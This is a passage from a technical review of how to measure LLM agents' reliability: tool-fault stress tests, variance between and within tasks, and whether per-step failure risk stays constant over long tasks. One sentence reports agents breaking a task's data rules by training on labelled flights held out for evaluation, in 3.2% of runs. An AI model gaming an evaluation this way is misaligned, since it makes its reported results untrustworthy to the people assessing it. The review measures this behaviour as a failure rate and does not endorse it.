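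The lighter changes replaced words with synonyms, altered date formats and reordered requirements. The heavier ones also added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections in the middle of the task. Half of the runs used tools set to fail in 17.5% of calls, through timeouts, rate limits (refusals after too many requests), incomplete responses, changed data formats or outdated data.

Under the heavier wording changes, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, so its failure rate almost quadrupled. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Gupta reports a success rate of 84.0% for Gemini when heavier wording changes and tool faults occurred together.

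The meaning of the 96.9% figure is unclear. It matches 155 successes in 160 runs, but each level of wording had 160 runs only if runs with and without tool faults are counted together. Gupta also gives 96.9% as the result without faults, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the faults from that of the wording. The comparison of fault types is also weak. Rate limits caused five failures in 80 runs and timeouts caused one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

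Agents seem to have more trouble with tools that return wrong data than with tools that visibly break. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo gave three OpenAI models five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. The models finished correctly in all 45 runs with slow tools, 37 of 45 with obviously garbled results, and only 20 of 45 with slightly wrong results. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in five agent configurations, which passed 92% of tests with faults in running the tools and 48% of tests with faults in the data. Both experiments are small. Still, Rabanser and colleagues may have missed the more dangerous kind of fault, because about 90% of the faults they injected were explicit errors.

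### Severity classes, conditional rates and weights

Reliability engineers can express many of these concerns as failure probabilities. They can estimate a separate probability for each severity class and each condition of use, then weight the conditions by how often they occur. Zhao notes that different consequences can justify separate severity categories. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend grouping an agent's demands by features that predict difficulty, such as task type and available evidence.

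Reporting failure rates by severity can be more informative than a combined safety score. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, multiply the average weight by the chance of a violation, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 20% of tasks and one that commits a severe violation in 5% both score 0.95. Separate rates for minor and severe violations would show the difference, as would reporting the chance of a violation and the average weight separately.

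Conditional failure rates can also describe predictability. Suppose an agent reports high confidence in 90% of its runs and fails in 2% of those, and reports low confidence in the other 10% and fails in 82% of those. Its overall failure rate is 10%, but a company that sends every low-confidence result to a person would have a 2% failure rate on the rest. These conditional rates are more useful to the company in deciding what to do than a discrimination score would be.

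Stress tests measure how often an agent fails under each condition, but not how often each condition occurs in real use. Taking Gupta's figures at face value, Gemini fails on 3.1% of requests with the original wording and 11.9% with the heavier changes. If 5% of users write like the heavily changed requests and the rest like the originals, the overall failure rate is 3.5%. If 60% do, it is 8.4%. Gupta chose the wording levels and fault mix by hand, so the benchmark can't show which figure is closer to real use. The advice to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark is not based on measured frequencies either.

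*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. This is a step towards real frequencies and better than inventing the mix, but people are more likely to report faults they notice, and the threads can't show how often a tool call fails.

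*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) has the same gap. It compares clean runs with runs in which two bits in one of the model's weights are flipped. Every faulted run contains a corrupted weight, so the comparison can estimate how much damage such corruption does but not how often it happens, which an operator would also need to know.

### Where the two sides still differ

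Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet apply the classical definition of reliability to agents. An agent may reach the right outcome by unsafe steps, so it can be unclear whether a run counts as a failure. It may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so it has no fixed operational profile. Its environment also keeps changing. The researchers present their measures as a first step and expect that agents will eventually need formal definitions of failure and exposure.

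This objection is stronger for some agents than for others. A shop can count returns and exchanges, but a general assistant that browses the web has no such list of tasks to count. Leaving out the profile doesn't avoid the problem, because an average over GAIA's questions still assumes a profile in which every question has equal weight.

It is also unclear whether separate measures will still matter as accuracy improves. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but they would worry about unpredictable failures in high-stakes work until success rates reached 99.9% to 99.999%. They also concede that if the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the one before.

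Variation in the execution path is the hardest concern to express as a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues value repeatable steps because they make an agent easier to audit, but they let users leave out the measure of repeatability because an agent that can take several routes may cope better with obstacles. An assessor who cares about cost or procedure can include either in the definition of failure, for example by counting any refund that costs more than a dollar to process as a failed run.

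## Whether repeated runs count as independent evidence

Failure rates, pass^k and consistency scores all come from counting runs, so an assessor has to know how much evidence each extra run adds. The binomial method draws a fresh demand for every run, which makes the runs independent. Most agent evaluations instead run each task on a fixed list several times. Ten runs of the same task share that task's difficulty, and they may share a memory or a server.

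### Splitting the variance

As in the binomial method, the variance of a single outcome, p(1 − p), is the sum of two parts. If task i fails with probability pᵢ, the *between-task variance*, B, is the variance of pᵢ across tasks, and the *within-task variance*, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Suppose an assessor draws n tasks from the operational profile and runs each one k times. The observed failure rate on one task differs from the overall rate p for two reasons. The task may be harder or easier than average, which contributes B to the variance, and its k runs scatter around pᵢ, which contributes W/k on average. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks divides the total by n:

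variance of the mean = B/n + W/(nk)

If the claim concerns only those n tasks, their failure probabilities are fixed and only the scatter of the runs remains:

variance of the mean = W/(nk)

Take an agent that fails in 30% of runs, with B at 0.15 and W at 0.06. The assessor runs 50 tasks ten times each:

| What the estimate describes | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same profile | 5.6 points | 19% to 41% |
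| These 50 tasks only | 1.1 points | 28% to 32% |
| 500 independent runs (a mistaken reading) | 2.0 points | 26% to 34% |

The mistaken reading makes the estimate look almost three times as precise as it really is for claims about new tasks, and about half as precise as it really is for claims about the 50 tasks.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information as the dependent runs. For a claim about new tasks, it is 0.21/0.00312, or about 67. One run of each task would have given 50, so the other 450 runs added as much information as 17 independent runs. Unlimited repeats of the same tasks would raise the total only to 70.

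A shortcut uses the *intraclass correlation*, ρ = B/(B + W), which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

effective sample size = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 1, every repeat of a task gives the same result and adds no information. The hazard-statement study came close to this case, since its 267 valid calls cover only nine substances.

To estimate B and W, an assessor needs to run each task k times, where k is at least two. The estimate of W is the average over tasks of k/(k − 1) times the observed failure rate times the observed success rate. The estimate of B is the variance of the observed failure rates across tasks minus W/k, which is roughly the part of that variance due to chance.

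### Which of the two claims applies?

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the narrower claim about only the tested tasks in a few cases, such as a driving test whose questions are published in advance or a particular open problem in mathematics. A company whose agent prepares the same 50 reports every week could also make this claim. But most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the agent will do on other tasks, so the uncertainty estimate they need has to include between-task variance.

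Published error bars often leave out the variation between tasks. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research by agents, calculates its standard errors only from the variation between repeated runs. It gives one agent a score of 0.505 before a round of self-improvement and 0.509 afterwards, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.004. Even on the benchmark's own tasks, that gain could be due to chance. The standard errors are right for those tasks but would be too small for a claim about research tasks in general.

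In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. For the typical model, an interval that treated all runs as independent was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

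Repeated runs added little information in that study because about 80% of problems had the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744, so 495 runs of one model carried as much information as about 125 independent ones. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical interval by at most 14%. The study tested single answers sampled at a low temperature of 0.3. Agents that take many steps may vary more.

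### Measurements on agents

Agents seem to vary more, at least in some tests. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. Half gave the same result every time (15 passed and one failed), compared with 80% of the LeetCode problems, though the difficulty of the tasks could explain some of the gap.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran search agents 64 times per question on GAIA, which Rabanser and colleagues also used. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. On FRAMES, a test in which the agent combines facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

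GPT-5 with search was run 64 times on each of the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level, and 44.2% of the 1,664 runs were correct. Runs on the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.629, so together they are equivalent to about 41 independent runs, and the standard error for new questions of this kind is about 7.8 points. The paper gives the correct formula for the variance, B/n + W/(nk), where B is the variance between questions, W is the variance within them, n is the number of questions and k is the number of runs per question. But it also recommends a simpler formula that treats every run as independent, which would give a standard error of 1.2 points here.

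Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high intraclass correlation as a sign of a consistent agent. This can mislead, because the correlation also rises when tasks differ more in difficulty. They conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent than GPT-4o, which got 6.6% right on the same 26 questions with a correlation of 0.304. But the reported figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run. Its correlation was higher only because its between-task variance exceeded GPT-4o's by an even larger factor.

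*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates the intraclass correlation separately for each task to distinguish real differences between versions of an agent from run-to-run noise. It does this because pooling the tasks would count differences in task difficulty as differences between versions, making the versions look easier to tell apart than they are.

### Ten passes over 500 tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether the agent's repair works. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the software that carries out the model's actions) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

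Across ten single passes over the benchmark, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who made one pass before a change and one after could easily mistake a difference that large for progress. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation and sometimes increased it.

Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For one agent, the median first difference was at the fifth token, or the 56th when the temperature was zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent had to change a component of Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run wrote about searching for the component, looked in a single file, and later put the fix in the wrong place in that file. The other wrote about checking the source code, searched the whole directory, and succeeded.

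If two runs of the same task diverge early, it is more plausible that they are independent given that task. They still aren't independent evidence about the agent's overall failure rate, because if the task is beyond the agent, every run can fail even when each takes a different path.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many passes a developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Each pass covers all 500 tasks, so the totals are 4,500 and 18,000 runs per agent.

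These numbers reflect only within-task variance. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, solved 63.5% of tasks with the simpler scaffold, and its score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across passes. Ten passes therefore estimate its score on these 500 tasks with a standard error of about 0.35 points. If the tasks in a pass succeed or fail independently, W is about 0.06 and B is about 0.17. The standard error for new tasks of the same kind is then about 1.9 points, and the 5,000 runs give about as much precision as 650 independent ones.

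Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of this problem, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. The choice of tasks then adds error only to the extent that the difference between the agents varies from task to task. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point and found that, on SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error of their difference as run-to-run variation did. Repeated runs are very useful for comparing such closely related models.

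Repeated runs are less useful when a change helps on some tasks and hurts on others. If the gain has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, testing 500 tasks leaves a standard error of 0.9 points in the average gain, however often the agents repeat them. Running those tasks 36 times each might show a 1-point gain on them, but could not show convincingly that the gain extends to other tasks.

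### Why pass^k exceeds the power of the average

It is tempting to estimate pass^5 by raising the average success rate to the fifth power. That works only if every task is equally hard. Let sᵢ be the chance of success on task i. If runs of the same task are independent, all k succeed with probability sᵢᵏ, and pass^k is the average of these values. For k of 2 or more, the curve xᵏ bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality

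average of sᵢᵏ ≥ (average of sᵢ)ᵏ

with equality only when all tasks have the same chance of success. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 30% on the rest. Its average is 60%, and the square of that is 36%. But pass^2 is the average of 81% and 9%, or 45%. The difference of 0.09 is exactly the between-task variance, since the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance.

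The inequality runs the other way for pass@k, because the chance of at least one success flattens out as sᵢ rises. Retrying therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests, and it didn't help the steady agent at all. Both effects are large in Bjarnason and colleagues' results:

| | DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 with nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 34.4% | 63.5% |
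| pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Measured pass^5 | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass@5 if all tasks were equally hard | 87.9% | 99.4% |
| Measured pass@5 | 52.9% | 76.2% |

A pass^5 higher than the fifth power of the average single-run pass rate shows that tasks differ in difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the runs of any one task influenced each other.

### One task and 584 runs

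By contrast, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in depth. The agent received a working program that predicted which American flights would leave late, and edited the code to improve the predictions. These were scored by AUROC on a million flights the agent never saw. Each run had its own container, a sealed copy of the working environment, so no files or memory carried over between runs.

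The experiments comprised 584 runs. In the main experiment, three agents each ran 52 times on each of two models. The averages of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107. When two agents were compared on the same model using three runs of each, the agent with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

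The estimated number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is 16 × (standard deviation / difference)². Detecting the 0.0091 gain from a larger model in the same family would take about 21 runs per model. Telling apart two agents that use the same model would take about 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model.

The study used only one task, so no number of runs could show which agent is better at programming in general. With n = 1, the variance for a claim about new tasks is B + W/k. More runs shrink W/k but leave B unchanged, and B can't be estimated from a single task. The same limit applies to failure rates. In the main experiment, 10 of 312 runs (3.2%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 5.8%) broke the task's rules on the use of data, for example by training on labelled flights reserved for evaluation. That interval applies only to this task, these rules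 and this mix of agents and models.

Even a small change to the task altered the results. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same finished programs on flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027. Detecting this smaller advantage would take about 82 runs per model instead of 21. They acknowledge this limit and say that tests with many tasks and few attempts per task are for a different question.

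### Runs that share memory, sessions or services

So far, runs of a task have shared only the task, but they may also affect one another. Suppose an assessor runs Mei Davis's request ten times without clearing the agent's memory. If the first run succeeds and the agent stores the two amounts, the next nine may simply copy them. If the first run stores a wrong amount, the next nine may repeat the mistake. In either case, the assessor has learned only how one run went and how it affected the others.

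Clearing the agent's memory before every run prevents earlier runs from affecting later ones through memory. But if the agent will remember earlier requests when customers use it, this measures a different failure rate from the one they will experience. The assessor should then sample whole sessions that reflect how people use the agent, reset the agent only between sessions, and treat the runs in each session as one cluster.

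Shared services make runs dependent even when the agent remembers nothing between them. The agent described earlier fails in 4% of runs when its tools work and in 50% when the payment system is down, which happens for 2% of requests, so its overall failure rate is 4.9%. If outages last a whole day, an assessor who makes all 1,000 test runs on one day will probably see a failure rate of about 4% and miss the problem. If the payment system is down that day, the assessor will see about 50%. Those 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 11. Spreading them over 100 days, ten a day, raises it to about 556, if outages on different days are unrelated.

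Shared conditions also distort pass^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that pass@k and pass^k normally require independent trials with the same chance of success. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time when a search service is working well and 50% when it is slow, and each condition holds on half of all days. The chance that two runs both succeed is 49% if they are on different days, which is the square of the 70% average, and 53% if they are on the same day. An assessor who runs each set of repeats within a single day will therefore overstate the chance that an agent gets a weekly report right two weeks in a row.

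### A hidden Markov model of long sessions

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, tried to measure dependence within a session. They extended HIP-LLM, which treats tasks as independent, with a hidden Markov model. In their model, a session of many questions has a hidden condition, or state, that can change after each question. The chance of success depends on the state and the type of question, so failures cluster if the states last a long time.

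The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on two reading datasets (BoolQ and RACE-H) and two programming datasets (DS-1000 and MBPP). Each model answered all the reading questions in one conversation and all the programming questions in another, with every earlier question and answer still in its context. Each task was a single question, so the experiment covers long sessions but not agents that use tools.

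The researchers chose the number of states by fitting models to the first 70% of each session and comparing how well the models predicted the rest. One state, which means no dependence, was best for Claude's programming and GPT-5.2's reading. They chose three states for Claude's reading and GPT-5.2's programming. In Claude's reading session, the three states had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and each tended to persist from one question to the next.

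The evidence for those extra states is weak. For Claude's reading, the predictive score (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcomes) improved from −72.43 with one state to −72.22 with three. The full series of test outcomes is therefore only about 1.2 times as probable under the three-state model as under the one-state model.

The wider intervals are also hard to interpret. In a simulation with strong dependence between outcomes, the independent model gave a 95% interval 2.4 percentage points wide, and the hidden Markov model gave one 16.2 points wide. When the researchers simulated independent outcomes, the widths were 2.6 and 14.6 points. Most of the extra width therefore came from fitting three states rather than from dependence, although the paper treats such widening as a sign that independent models are overconfident.

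The real data also suggest that dependence on order did not cause the wide interval. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues shuffled Claude's recorded reading results, which should remove any such dependence. If dependence had caused the width, shuffling should have narrowed the interval, but it went from 21.8 points wide to 22.8.

The simulation shows that the method can detect strong dependence, because the predictive score improved by about 21 when such dependence was present. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and warn against treating it as direct evidence about real conversations. The experiment gives an assessor a usable model of dependence, but no good estimate of how much dependence to expect.

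### Checking independence in a given evaluation

The first safeguard is to reset everything between runs, as the binomial method assumes, including closing any open sessions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used containers to reset everything on their side, but they could not reset the company's servers that ran the models. Zhou and colleagues likewise say that caching and changes in the service could violate their assumption that runs are independent. Running the same few tasks at the start and end of an evaluation can show whether something has carried over.

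To test for the effects of conditions that can't be reset, the assessor runs the whole set of tasks once in each of several blocks, on different days and in a different random order each time. If outcomes within a block are independent once the tasks are fixed, the block scores should have a variance of W/n. Wang derives this equality and notes that it fails when a shared factor makes the outcomes in a block rise and fall together.

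In the example of 50 tasks with W at 0.06, the standard deviation between blocks should be about 3.5 points. If ten blocks have a standard deviation of 6 points, a shared condition is almost certainly affecting the scores. The test is fairly insensitive, because with ten blocks only a standard deviation above about 4.7 points would be surprising. Bjarnason and colleagues tested whether the scores of their ten passes followed a normal distribution, and 11 of the 12 groups were consistent with one. That supports their calculation of how many passes a developer needs, but it doesn't show that the passes were independent, because scores that depend on a shared condition can also be normally distributed.

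If each block includes every agent, blocks also protect comparisons between agents from changes over time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the smaller model one day and the larger one the next instead of alternating between them, so a change at the provider could have contributed to the difference. They give two reasons to doubt this: the first and second halves of the larger model's runs had the same average to four decimal places, and an earlier comparison on a single day had found a similar gain of 0.0075.

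The assessor can use clustered intervals to allow for dependence between runs without modelling it. These come from a bootstrap like TraceToChain's, except that it resamples whole tasks, each with all its runs, instead of single runs. If runs share sessions or days, the assessor should resample whole sessions or days. The intervals remain valid however strongly the runs within a cluster depend on one another, provided the clusters are independent and there are enough of them; nine substances or three days would be too few.

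Predictive checks test whether earlier outcomes help to predict later ones. Suppose a session of 200 tasks in random order contains 20 failures. If order doesn't matter, a failure should immediately follow another failure about twice. If it happens eight times, shuffling the outcomes thousands of times will almost never produce so many. The random order is important because several hard tasks in a row would also produce a cluster of failures. A more demanding check is to fit two models to the early sessions, one that assumes outcomes depend on earlier ones and one that doesn't, and compare their predictions for later sessions.

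None of these comparisons can detect a condition that stays the same throughout the evaluation. Zhou and colleagues sent their five runs of each problem as separate requests in a single batch, and acknowledge that their checks could not detect a link between runs that was constant across the batch. An assessor has to repeat some of the runs on another day or through another provider to find such a link.

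## Whether the risk of failure per step stays constant

Independent runs show how often an agent fails on tasks like those in the test. People also want to predict failures on longer tasks, which cost more to test. This is easy if the risk per step is constant. A run that faces the same risk h at every step gets through T steps with probability

(1 − h)^T

If the risk of failure per step, h, stays constant at 1%, an agent completes 10 steps without failing 90.4% of the time, 50 steps 60.5% of the time and 200 steps 13.4% of the time. An assessor could then estimate h from ten-step runs and use it to predict the success rate of 200-step runs without carrying any out.

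Ten-step runs can't confirm that the risk of failure per step stays constant. Suppose the risk is 1% for the first ten steps and then changes. If it falls to 0.5%, 34.9% of 200-step runs succeed, and if it rises to 2%, only 1.9% do. A ten-step test would give the same result whether the risk later fell, rose or stayed at 1%. A Markov chain with fixed probabilities doesn't guarantee constant risk either. In the invented agent with "plan" and "act" states, the risk alternates between 2% and 5%.

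### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued for constant risk in 2025. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured the length of a task by the time a person needs for it and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

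S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Here t is the time the task takes a human and H is the agent's half-life. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent must get every one right. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success.

The data came from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. For each agent, they fitted a logistic curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete the task. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

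Ord drew exponential curves over the results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, though they use one parameter instead of two. He called this evidence only suggestive because he had not formally compared the fits and had only one set of tasks.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant half-life of 1.5 hours would predict 0.4% for the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the chart might combine people of different abilities.

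### The 80% horizon as a test

Constant risk implies that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The measured ratios are lower:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more (assumed) | 186 minutes | 0.19 or less |

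The 289-minute figure for Opus 4.5 on METR's original tasks comes from METR (2026), and the 27-minute figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On METR's larger set of 228 tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 320 minutes before a later correction to the method.

The figures for Mythos Preview are the newest and the least reliable. The only source found for its 80% horizon is Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added the model in May 2026, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

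The results for any one model are noisy. If risk were constant, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, a ratio of 0.32. METR's interval for the 50% horizon starts at 110 minutes, but the 27-minute figure is also uncertain. The pattern across models is more convincing. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which means ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. METR's choice of a logistic curve doesn't explain these low ratios, because a logistic curve that matches a constant-risk curve in height and slope at the 50% point has a ratio of 0.37.

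So risk per human minute probably isn't constant across METR's tasks, but human minutes are a different measure from agent steps. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because the agents take fewer actions. If tasks that take people four times as long took agents only twice as many steps, an agent with a constant risk per step would have a ratio of 0.10, close to the figure for Opus 4.5.

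### Does the risk fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

The risk is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for recent models, and 0.37 for people. He concluded that an agent that survives the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail.

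Ord found this convincing and withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The change matters most for high success rates. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has a 99% horizon of 1.7 minutes if risk is constant, but only about six seconds if κ is 0.6.

METR's logistic curve fits about as well as Hamilton's Weibull curve, with each fitting better for seven models. Opus 4.5 is also hard to explain with a Weibull curve, because its ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a κ of about 0.48, yet Hamilton's fit gave it a κ similar to other agents'. Ord suspects that this discrepancy is due to noise.

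A more basic problem is that each task in METR's data has only one length. Hamilton's κ therefore describes how success differs between short and long tasks, and risk may change differently as an agent works through a single task.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

A mixture of tasks can produce falling risk even if the risk never changes within any of them. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a risk of 1% per step, and half are hard, with a risk of 10% per step:

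| Steps completed | Easy runs surviving | Hard runs surviving | Hard share of survivors | Risk at next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 34.9% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 12.2% | 12.9% | 2.2% |
| 40 | 66.9% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The average risk falls because the hard runs fail first, leaving mostly easy ones. If an assessor saw 62.7% of ten-step runs succeed and raised that to the fourth power, they would predict 15% success at 40 steps, but the true figure is 34%.

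Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's logistic curve can be reproduced exactly by a mixture of tasks with constant risk, or by a mixture of tasks in which the risk rises. In one simulation, every task had constant risk, but a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a κ of 0.53. Hamilton's estimates therefore can't show that risk falls within a task.

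METR's tasks differ greatly in difficulty, even at similar lengths. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them.

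The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An agent's 80% horizon can therefore be much shorter than its 50% horizon simply because the 80% horizon falls in or near this range, as Opus 4.5's does at 27 minutes.

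*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* drops the idea that risk accumulates during a task and instead treats the task's duration like the strength of an opponent in chess. In the simplest version, an agent of strength A succeeds on a task of length t with probability A/(A + t), so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is very close to the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under this model, an agent may fail a long task because it never has an idea the task requires, in which case dividing the failure among steps would make little sense.

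### When agents correct their errors

Hamilton and Ord both consider whether error correction explains why people's success declines more slowly. But correction doesn't by itself make the risk keep falling. If an agent makes an error in 5% of steps and immediately corrects 80% of its errors, it succeeds much more often than an agent that corrects nothing, but its risk of an uncorrected error is still constant, at 1% per step.

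Delays change the result slightly. Suppose at each step after an error, the agent has a 40% chance of correcting it, a 10% chance of making it permanent and a 50% chance of leaving it as it is. A run succeeds if it ends without an error. The success rate is 95.0% for one-step tasks, 92.3% for two-step tasks and 90.5% for three-step tasks. The proportional loss from each extra step falls from 5% to 2.9% and then 1.9%, because slightly longer tasks give the agent time to fix its mistakes. By about ten steps, the loss settles at 0.9% per step.

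Correction at a fixed rate therefore changes the risk of failure per step only at the start of a run. For the risk to keep falling through a long run, the agent would have to make fewer errors as it went on or get better at correcting them, perhaps because it had written tests that caught new mistakes. The risk could also rise, since an agent may build on an early error or lose track of a long record of its own work.

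### A test using repeated runs

Repeated runs can separate some of these explanations. If an agent has constant risk per step on a task, it is as likely to succeed in both of two runs at length t as in one run at length 2t, because the total risk is the same. This also holds for a mixture of tasks if the mixture is the same at every length. In the example of easy and hard tasks, the probability is 47.0% both for two successes on a ten-step task and for one success on a twenty-step task.

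If the risk of failure per step falls during a task, the second half of a long run is safer than a fresh run, so two separate runs of length t are less likely to both succeed than one run of length 2t is to succeed. If the risk rises, two successes at t are more likely than one at 2t. Ruiqi Zhao used this comparison to estimate the length at which one success is as likely as two at t. Constant risk would make that length 2t. On METR's larger set of tasks, the median model's estimate was about 1.6t.

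No model's results clearly showed falling risk. Several showed rising risk, depending on which runs and tasks Zhao included. The table counts frontier models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, whose 95% interval excluded both constant and falling risk:

| Data used | Original tasks | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
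| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Runs in the same batch may share a server problem, which would make their results agree more often. That agreement would look like rising risk, so pairs of runs from different batches are safer to use. The last row is a reason for doubt because the result for the larger set disappears when the analysis uses only tasks that people completed under timed conditions.

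Merlet Echavarría, whom Zhao cites, analysed sets of four runs. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If risk were constant, it would be four times shorter. This also suggests that risk isn't constant, but the analysis uses the same METR data.

The evidence against falling risk is not yet strong. Zhao's work is a new single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, which Zhao then checked. The analysis assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a four-hour one. If the second assumption is wrong, the results might only mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need.

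### Ten models on tasks of four lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, designed a benchmark to measure how success changes with task length. It has 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally between four ranges of estimated time a human would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

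The average success rate with the simpler scaffold was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes and 52.1% on longer ones. The drop was much larger for some models than others. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 92.9% on the shortest tasks to 79.8% on the longest, while Mistral Nemo's fell from 53.5% to 8.1%.

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed subtasks, weighted by importance:

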